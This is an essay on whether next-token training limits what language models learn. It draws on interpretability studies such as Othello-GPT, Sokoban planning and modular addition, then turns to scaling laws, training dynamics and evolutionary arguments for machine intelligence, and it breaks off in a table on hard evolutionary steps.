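In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that critics who call an AI "just" a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped a system with the processes inside it. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring survival and reproduction, but a person doing a mathematics problem is not thinking about reproduction, or working out that a correct answer leads to good grades, a job, money and eventually children. Selection for reproduction also shaped the brains of monks, who choose celibacy.

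Alexander admits that this comparison mixes two levels. Evolution corresponds more closely to the AI companies, which choose the learning method, while next-token prediction corresponds to learning within a lifetime. For learning within a lifetime, the essay relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensations and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. On this view, a child learns addition partly because it helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Predictive coding is influential but unproven as a general account of the brain. The comparison with evolution does not depend on it, because one case of a process that selected for one thing and produced an ability to do another is enough to refute the general inference.

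The same comparison cannot show that language models think. Selection for reproduction produced both mathematicians and bacteria, so we cannot determine whether a system can reason from the selection criterion alone. Alexander goes further, saying that the structures inside both humans and AIs look like "good, normal thinking". That may be right, but showing it requires evidence from inside the models. The objective can still make some traits more likely than others.

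### A board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to read some fact from the activity of a network's units, to look for information inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the risk of being misled by probes to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance. The paper warns that probes, and even methods that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A convincing study therefore needs to include a comparison with an untrained network or another simple control, and preferably to test whether changing the supposed representation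 changes the output as predicted.

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran both checks in 2022 on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. They trained it on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, and did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, only about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. Memorisation could not explain this, because the network did about as well on a quarter of the possible openings when those openings were left out of its training data.

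Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. Next, the researchers changed the network's internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, and the average number of errors, judged by the legal moves on that board, fell from about 2.7 to 0.1. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game could reach.

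These probes were small neural networks, so they might have partly reconstructed the board themselves. Linear probes had failed to classify discs as black or white, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that such probes succeed when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network represented the discs relative to the player about to move, which is convenient because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players.

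Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the second premise in its narrow sense. It was trained to predict the next token, yet it represents the state of the board, which nobody labelled for it, and uses that representation to choose moves. However, a 2024 analysis by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others suggests that the network works out the board with a large collection of local rules of thumb rather than an elegant procedure.

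### Planning without a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and a small penalty for each step. The network could pass information through its layers several times before each move, but it contained no search procedure or simulator of the game.

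In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside such an agent. They used linear probes to test whether the network's activity at each square of the board encoded the direction from which the agent would later step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would later push a box off it. These probes did better than similar probes that read the picture of the puzzle directly, so the information did not come simply from the layout. The decoded plans grew from the boxes towards the targets and from the targets back towards the boxes, and they improved as the network ran more internal steps. By writing a different route into the network's activity, the researchers could make the agent follow that route instead of a shorter one.

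A group led by Mohammad Taufeeque found that an agent trained to play Sokoban sometimes walks in circles at the start of a hard puzzle, despite the penalty for each step. Giving it time to compute before its first move made it solve more puzzles and walk in circles less often. The agent did not learn from text, so these results are not direct evidence about language models. But its weights came from the same kind of local search as a language model's, and that search found a planning method that nobody had supplied.

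In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team tested whether the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

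To trace such features, the team replaced parts of the network with a trained substitute whose units were easier to interpret, and used it to estimate how those units influenced one another. In the original model, suppressing the "rabbit" feature then produced a line ending in "habit", and adding a "green" feature produced a sensible line ending in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word about 70% of the time. As a control, the team made the same change at other tokens, which had little effect on the choice of rhyme. The planned word also influenced the words before it, so the model was constructing the line to reach that ending.

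This planning extends only one line ahead, and the team's method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tested. It still contradicts the idea that a model producing one token at a time can take account of only one token at a time. Pretraining itself encourages some looking ahead, because the computation at each position can also help with predictions at later positions.

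### Counting characters on a curve

Predicting a line break in text with a fixed line width is plainly a next-token task. The model has to work out how many characters the current line already contains, how long lines usually are, and whether the next word will fit. Its input is tokens of varying length, with no character counts.

In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The model places the possible counts along a twisting curve in six dimensions. Giving each count its own dimension would take about 100 dimensions for a 100-character line, and putting them all on one straight line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. Attention heads then rotate one such curve relative to another, which lets the model compare the current count with the line width. Scott Alexander's essay uses this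 result as an example of how strange the inside of a next-token predictor can be.

To see why rotation helps, suppose character counts lie on a circle, with 3.6 degrees per character. A line width of 40 lies at 144 degrees, and a count of 35 lies at 126. Rotating the count by 18 degrees aligns it with the line width only when exactly five characters remain. Another attention head with a different rotation can respond when ten remain. If the next word has eight letters, the model needs a line break when five characters remain but not when ten do.

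When the researchers altered the count encoded on the curve, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly. Inserting "@@", which programming tools use to mark positions in files, interfered with the attention heads and disrupted the count, while most other pairs of characters had much less effect. A table of which token usually follows which would not produce this mistake.

### Two ways to add on a clock

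Training on one objective can also produce different algorithms. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 10 + 5 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this with 113 numbers. The network places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. These add up to 450, or 90 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 3. The network adds the angles by multiplying the numbers' coordinates, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

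Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second solution, which they called the pizza algorithm to distinguish it from the clock. A pizza network also places the numbers around a circle, but it averages the two points. The average of 10 and 5 lies in the direction halfway between them, at 225 degrees. Doubling this gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, again the position of 3. The average of 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees, which also doubles to 90.

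The average gets closer to the centre of the circle as the two numbers get further apart, so the pizza algorithm's signal depends on which numbers it adds. If the numbers are at angles A and B, the signal has strength |cos((A − B)/2)|:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Answer | Clock signal | Pizza signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 9 + 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

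In the last row, the two points are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which has no direction. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on all of them.

Zhong and colleagues used the dependence on the difference between the numbers to tell which algorithm a network had learned. Small changes to the architecture or starting weights could switch it from one to the other, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one more general method, which combines rough clues from several circles. The number of algorithms therefore depends on how finely we distinguish them. At any level of detail, the network computes the sum instead of looking it up, but we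 cannot tell how from the objective alone.

### Predicting orbits without the force law

A network can also predict well while having a poor model of the world. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on millions of sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next positions almost perfectly. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

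The researchers trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet, reasoning that a model which already represented forces would learn this easily and apply it to new cases. Its predictions were poor. A program that searched for the formula that best described them returned nonsensical expressions, which differed between samples of solar systems. As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to a model that was given the true masses and positions, and recovered Newton's law.

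Predicting the planet's positions accurately did not require the force law. Suppose a planet moves at a steady speed around a circle, turning 60 degrees between observations. If positions are measured from the circle's centre, the next position is the latest position minus the one before it. For example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) give (−0.5, 0.87), which is correct. The rule works for any force that keeps the planet on the same path at the same speed, so learning the force would not improve predictions of that path.

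Vafa and colleagues found a related weakness in models trained on Othello, which tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the evidence for a board inside Othello-GPT, since a network can represent a board without relying on all of it when it learns a new task. But it means a successful probe is not enough to establish a complete world model.

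The orbit result also doesn't prove that transformers cannot learn forces. Ziming Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that a transformer given a long history of positions learned to fit ellipses, while one given only the immediate past learned a representation of Newtonian forces. The second network had too little of the orbit to extrapolate from its overall shape.

### The 2026 dispute over understanding networks

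Whether such studies can answer the question for the largest models depends on how well researchers can understand those models. Guest and colleagues deny that the networks are mysterious. They argue that because people designed the networks, experts already know their structure, their purpose and the function they are supposed to approximate. In their view, calling a network a black box is a way to sell it by mystifying it. They add that all computational systems, even pendulums and databases, can behave in ways nobody can predict, and that experts still understand their computational properties.

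Two networks can match on everything in this list even if one adds using the "clock" algorithm and the other using the "pizza" algorithm. Guest and colleagues are right that the mathematics of each unit is known and contains nothing mystical. But the list leaves out the algorithm that the weights carry out, which matters to anyone who wants to know when the network will fail. The dispute is partly about whether "understanding" a network means knowing the mathematics of its units or knowing its algorithm.

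Researchers who study the algorithms disagree about whether networks are hopelessly tangled. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata that the AI company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that they are not. Many researchers had come to believe in superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. A famous example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped find the early evidence for superposition, now thinks the field misread it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata explains the neuron's responses by a V shape common to both.

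Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that grow by extending an existing role. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", where the "i" and "y" are not adjacent. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

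Critics cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* objected that the essay promises too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports Neel Nanda's objection that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that solve particular safety problems.

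Two studies in November 2026 gave firmer evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the essay, with Cammarata as a co-author, examined a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers on each run raised the language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. Research agents wrote short descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and a second model used them to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since a neuron for Colorado is unlikely to respond to a random passage. A harder test simulated a neuron's activity from its description. Where the neuron is strongly active, the simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated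 roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

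Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right, because a description of a neuron is only a small part of an explanation of a network. In the modular addition networks, a researcher could label every neuron with the circle it responds to and still not know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because that depends on how the neurons combine. In language models with billions of parameters, researchers have traced such combinations for a few behaviours, including rhymes and line breaks, but have no comparable account of how a model solves a hard mathematics problem.

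## What the objective and the course of training do predict

Researchers can predict some of a language model's mistakes without knowing which algorithm its weights carry out. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did so by analysing the problem the model is trained to solve. They borrowed the approach from biology and cognitive science. For example, a bird called Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds each year and has to find them again. Biologists could therefore predict that it remembers places better than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on hidden seeds, without examining either bird's brain, and experiments found that it does.

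### Predictions from the task, the data and the architecture

For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, the data are mostly Internet text, and the architecture is a neural network, which learns statistical patterns. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from these facts:

- A model will do better on a common task than on an equally complex rare one, because its training text contained more examples.
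- It will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
- It will also do better when the input is likely, but this effect will be weaker.

The second prediction comes from Bayes' rule, by which the best continuation of an input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so only one message fits a given code. The first factor should therefore determine the answer, but a network estimates it imperfectly. Suppose its estimate favours the correct message over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in ordinary text. Together, the two factors favour the wrong message by 10 to 1. If the estimate favoured the correct message by 1,000 to 1, the two factors together would favour it by 10 to 1.

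*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies McCoy and colleagues' approach as computational-level analysis, which describes the problem a system solves but not the steps it takes to solve it. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model calculates these two factors.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. For the likely sentences, they took 100 sentences from a news site. They then replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and shuffled the result to make very unlikely sequences. Both models could spell almost all of 1,000 test words, so ignorance of spelling does not explain their errors. GPT-4 gave these results:

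| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Likely answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Likely input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

Some of the errors replaced unusual text with more familiar text. In one coded sentence, GPT-4 turned the invented name "Annathon" into "Annabeth".

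The predictions imply that one version of a task will be harder than another, not that a model cannot do it, and better prompts raised accuracy considerably. The pattern also does not support the conclusion that a model is "just" a next-token predictor, because other systems would show it too. Any system that falls back on its expectations when it is unsure will favour likely answers, as a person does when reading a smudged letter, and almost any learner does better with more examples.

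### How much of the pattern remains

OpenAI trained its o1 model, previewed in September 2024, by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in hidden text before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

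With o1, the effect of task rarity on accuracy nearly disappeared in the original tests. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, but used far more hidden tokens for the second letters. The accuracy gap returned on harder material. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more reliably in alphabetical order than in reverse.

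McCoy and colleagues think their approach should predict this, since o1 probably had a great deal of next-token training as well as the reinforcement learning. That is reasonable, but it makes the approach hard to refute, because they can attribute any improvement to the new objective and any remaining weakness to the old one. Predicting the size of the remaining effect in advance would be a stricter test.

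Later studies provide less direct evidence:

- *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gave GPT-4o a cipher with a shift of 12. In one of the test conditions, it got 36% of natural texts exactly right and 20% of random ones.
- *CipherBank* (2025) reports many errors on names, even from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Names are harder to guess from context than ordinary words, so this fits the pattern.
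- *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that a change of vocabulary caused errors in logic puzzles. Models also failed on longer versions of easy tasks, but there the likely cause is that small errors accumulate.
- *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that Llama-3.2 represents the correct number of repeated words internally, while one block of the network produces a fixed wrong answer. A wrong count therefore need not come from uncertainty about the input.

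The pattern clearly persisted in models after GPT-4, but these results don't measure it in the strongest models of late 2026. Those models can also write and run a short program that decodes unlikely messages as reliably as likely ones.

### A shortcut in next-token training

Rarity in the training data does not explain every failure of next-token training. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task that networks fail to learn from 200,000 examples.

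Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from the more familiar criticism that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains an error about 87% of the time. But that problem arises when a trained model runs, and a program that checks the answer and backtracks might repair it. They were concerned with teacher forcing, the usual practice of giving the network the correct preceding tokens during training.

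Their task is to find a path through a graph in which several separate paths lead out from one central point. For example, a graph might have two paths from point 5:

- 5 → 12 → 40 → 8
- 5 → 33 → 71 → 20

The network receives the links in random order, together with the start, 5, and the goal, 20. It has to write the path 5, 33, 71, 20. The only hard choice is between 12 and 33, which the network can make by tracing the path backwards from 20 to 71 to 33.

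Teacher forcing makes the later tokens too easy to predict. When the network has to predict 71, its input already contains 33, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 33. This shortcut works for every token after the first choice, without any planning. Once the network has learned it, those tokens no longer provide a training signal for tracing backwards.

Only the first choice still provides such a signal, and it gives no partial credit. If the backward trace has five steps and the network could use any of ten operations at each, there are 100,000 combinations, and getting four steps right is no better than getting none. Hidden parities are hard for local search for a similar reason.

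Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks until they fitted the training graphs perfectly, which required memorising the first choices. They then tested the networks on new graphs of the same shape and size, and compared the results with two other ways of training:

| Training method | Path information in the input | Result on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward path, next token | The correct path so far | No better than picking a path at random |
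| Reversed path, next token | The correct path so far, starting from the goal | Much better, even without pretraining |
| Forward path, all tokens together | None | Success on some easier graphs, but usually could not fit the training data |

To confirm that the networks used the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. The networks nearly always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

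The failure occurred in transformers and in Mamba, an architecture that processes text with a running memory instead of attention. Both learned the task when the researchers reversed the path, which suggests that the training method caused the failure, but reversing the path also turns each step into a simple lookup. The third method's success is better evidence, because the network had to find the first step from the graph alone. Since this worked only on some easier graphs, the larger graphs may still have been too hard for these architectures to solve in one go.

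A perfect next-token predictor would choose the right first step, so the objective by itself favours planning. We can predict the failure to plan only if we also consider what the network learns first and which training signals then disappear.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories, where an author may plan the ending before the beginning, but they did not test this. A reasoning model can avoid the problem in the path task by writing out the backward trace before its answer. Changing the objective has had mixed results on ordinary text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares training methods on models with 1.3 billion parameters. Two methods that predict several tokens ahead did not significantly improve on next-token training in multiple-choice tests, but a third method, which also trains the network to predict its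 own next internal state, gave a significant improvement.

### Scaling laws

Developers can forecast a model's overall loss before they train it. As *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) puts it, the loss depends in "an almost law-like manner" on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

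N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The formula implied that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data. DeepMind tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much computation as its earlier model Gopher:

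| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and also did better on most tests of ability. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used training runs with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of code.

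Such forecasts depend on the fit. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed DeepMind's data and estimated E at 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model like Chinchilla, the two versions of the formula predict losses that differ by less than 0.04, but they give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall. A fit also applies only to a particular kind of data and training method.

A forecast of the loss does not show which abilities a model will have, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a model learns to multiply and its probability for the correct answer rises from 1% to 100%, its loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but its average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to see on the loss curve.

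Abilities can also appear to arise suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If all 20 tokens of an answer must be right, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time succeeds on 12% of problems. At 99% per token, it succeeds on 82%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing scores like this. A smoother score makes such a jump easier to anticipate, but researchers must first choose the ability and measure it in smaller models.

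OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on a set of programming problems and predicted its success rate well. It also reported that the trend failed to predict GPT-4's performance on another task, judging past decisions without being swayed by how they turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 did very well.

### What networks learn first

A scaling law predicts the loss at the end of training. Networks also tend to learn patterns in a regular order, partly because gradient descent learns stronger features first, as in the earlier example with two features.

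Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2019 that a linear classifier could achieve almost all of the early improvement seen in image classifiers, and that more complex behaviour came later. Much of the early progress in language models comes from learning the frequencies of single words and then of short word combinations. Nora Belrose and colleagues reported evidence of this order in 2024.

In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard University, recalls trying as an undergraduate to train networks on informal social media posts. A natural approach was to start with well-edited newspaper text and switch to the posts later, but she says that an easy task early in training does serious harm at larger scales. The network learns a simple solution and then starts memorising the exceptions, so it may generalise poorly.

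This seems to conflict with the experiments in which easier steps helped networks learn parities, but those steps were parts of the final answer, whereas newspaper text may teach rules that informal writing often breaks. Saphra also says that early events sometimes matter a great deal and sometimes unexpectedly don't, so the order of learning is only a rough guide to what a particular change will do.

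### Saphra's evolutionary approach

Most research on the internals of networks examines them after training. Saphra argues that researchers should also study how the internals developed. She adapts a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky about biology and evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, objects that Dobzhansky's remark leaves out the mechanism by which trial and error produces a working design. For trained networks, researchers know that mechanism exactly and can rerun it with changes.

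This is useful, for example, in explaining why some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. The network may not need these neurons. When Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a penalty to the loss in 2020 to discourage this selectivity during training, one network's accuracy on new images rose by more than two percentage points. Saphra suggests that such neurons may be vestigial, meaning they developed early and no longer matter.

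In 2023, Omkar Ranadive and colleagues followed these neurons through training. In a standard classifier, selective neurons appeared in the first few passes through the data and then became much less common. Suppressing them early damaged the final network, while suppressing them later had little effect. The selective neurons that remained were therefore left over from an earlier stage of training, when they were useful. Someone who examined only the finished network could wrongly conclude either that it depended on them or that they had never mattered.

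Training history can also support the claim that a structure is important to a model's performance. In a 2023 study, Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues trained a model to fill in missing words. Some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, and soon afterwards the model improved quickly on difficult grammar tests. When the researchers penalised this structure throughout training, the improvement did not occur. When they suppressed it only briefly at the start, the final model was better than one trained without suppression.

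Saphra considers turning off a neuron in a finished model weaker evidence. The model may become worse at French because the neuron interacts strongly with many others, even if French is not the neuron's function. She also compares training runs that differ only in their random starting points. If a structure and a behaviour occur together across many runs, they are more likely to be connected, although a third feature could cause both. These methods need several runs and copies of the model saved during training, which companies rarely provide for large models.

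### Circuits as units of selection

Some researchers take the comparison with evolution further. They describe circuits, which are groups of connected units that together perform some function, as competitors that training selects among, much as natural selection acts on genes or organisms.

A small example shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose two circuits contribute u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ to an output that should equal 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If each circuit starts with u = v and the learning rate is small, its contribution p grows at a rate of 2ep, where e is the remaining error. Each contribution therefore grows in proportion to its current size, as a population of bacteria does, so if the first starts ten times as large as the second, it stays ten times as large. When no error remains, growth stops and the first circuit supplies about 91% of the output.

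*Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post on how new units of selection arise, explains that a fitness advantage s has a reliable effect only if s times the effective population size is at least about 1. In an effective population of 1,000, chance therefore outweighs an advantage of 0.05%. Weak chemical pathways might escape this limit by routing their effects through a shared core, so that changes to them matter more. The post calls such a group a coalition. Selection can begin to act on the whole coalition if its members reproduce together and it can exclude outsiders and suppress internal competition. The writer hopes to apply this account to circuits in Claude.

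The transfer is difficult because circuits do not reproduce and a network has no population size to put into the formula. SGD is noisy, but backpropagation still computes a slope for each weight, however small that weight's effect.

In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a later essay from the same blog, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) identifies the definition of a circuit as a more basic problem. The essay began as an attempt to reconcile circuits with gradient descent, on the assumption that the definition could be filled in later. CarolusRenniusVitellius now thinks the definition is the main problem, because the theory makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

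The small example has this problem too. Its hidden units are linear, so a researcher can describe their joint activity using two new axes, rotated by about 27 degrees, without changing what the network computes. Along these axes, the two circuits are the same size throughout training.

Networks with rectified linear units do not allow such a rotation, so individual neurons are a more natural choice of axes in these networks. Tigges and colleagues go further and treat neurons as the basic units of computation in a language model, but they also had to group the connections running through each neuron to work out its separate functions. A circuit usually involves many neurons, and without a rule for deciding which neurons belong together, nobody can test whether training selects one circuit over another.

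## Evolution as evidence that blind search can produce capable systems

Some comparisons with evolution need no theory of what competes inside a network. The simplest uses only the outcome: natural selection has no foresight, and it produced human beings. Applied to neural networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Blind local search produced human intelligence.
2. Gradient descent is a local search of at least comparable power.
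3. Gradient descent can therefore produce human-level intelligence.

Human evolution is a counterexample to the general claim that hill climbing cannot produce capable systems. To draw conclusions about gradient descent, we also need to know how the two searches compare. Whether developers could afford such a search is a separate question.

### From Turing to Masley

Alan Turing used evolution as a model for building intelligent machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. Nobody would get the child program right the first time, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the program's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster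 than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that repairs it.

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec took animal minds as evidence that machine intelligence was possible, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out as two premises in 2010: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

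Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. In the first, engineers simulate evolution on fast computers. In the second, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers can probably solve it by their own methods. The second version assumes that engineers can do whatever evolution can. Shulman and Bostrom note that this assumption needs independent support, and that anyone confident enough in engineers doesn't need evolution as evidence.

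Either version would fail if evolution had help that engineers cannot get, such as a non-physical mind. The blogger Andy Masley (2026) argues against this possibility in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*. He is answering the many people who accept evolution but still talk as if "real" understanding or creativity could not be a physical process. If nothing guided evolution, a blind process built all of human thought from physical parts in small steps. In Masley's view, selection could have used a non-physical ingredient only if it affected bodies, and those effects would have to be large enough for selection to exploit but too small for any physics experiment to detect. Someone could still believe in a non-physical side of the mind that has no effects, but it would make no difference to what an organism can do, and a machine would lose no abilities by lacking it.

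### Observer selection

A mechanical process can succeed by luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. There may be a smooth path of small improvements from the first nervous systems to human brains, so that intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Or intelligence may require so much luck that it evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, any species that considers the question will find that evolution produced it, because planets where intelligence didn't evolve have no one to consider it. The fact that we evolved might therefore not be evidence of how hard it is for evolution to produce intelligence.

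Philosophers disagree about this. Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and intelligence arises either on all of them or on only one. Both possibilities seem equally likely at first, and every planet with intelligent life has the same population.

- According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. In both cases, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so your existence favours neither.
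- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. If intelligence arises everywhere, there are 1,000 times as many observers, so this possibility becomes 1,000 times as likely as the other.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument, but it does so almost regardless of the evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting against the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, even if all other evidence favoured that hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. They acknowledge that some people will find this conclusion objectionable.

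### Clever animals and the age of the Earth

Under the self-sampling assumption, we can still learn from events that our own existence did not require, such as octopuses becoming clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use, and so did crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution therefore produced complex learning several times from a primitive start, so this step towards human intelligence was probably not a fluke.

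These cases cover only part of the path to human-level thought. All these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and neurons may have been a very unlikely accident. A crow's brain might work in a way that evolution could not extend to human-level thought. No surviving species except humans has reached that level, either because it is hard to reach or because the first species to reach it prevents others from doing so.

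The timing of human evolution limits how many very unlikely steps it involved. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Earth will probably stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years out of a total of about 5.5 billion, so humans appeared after 80% of the available time. Among planets that complete all n steps, a fraction 0.8ⁿ do so this early:

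| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
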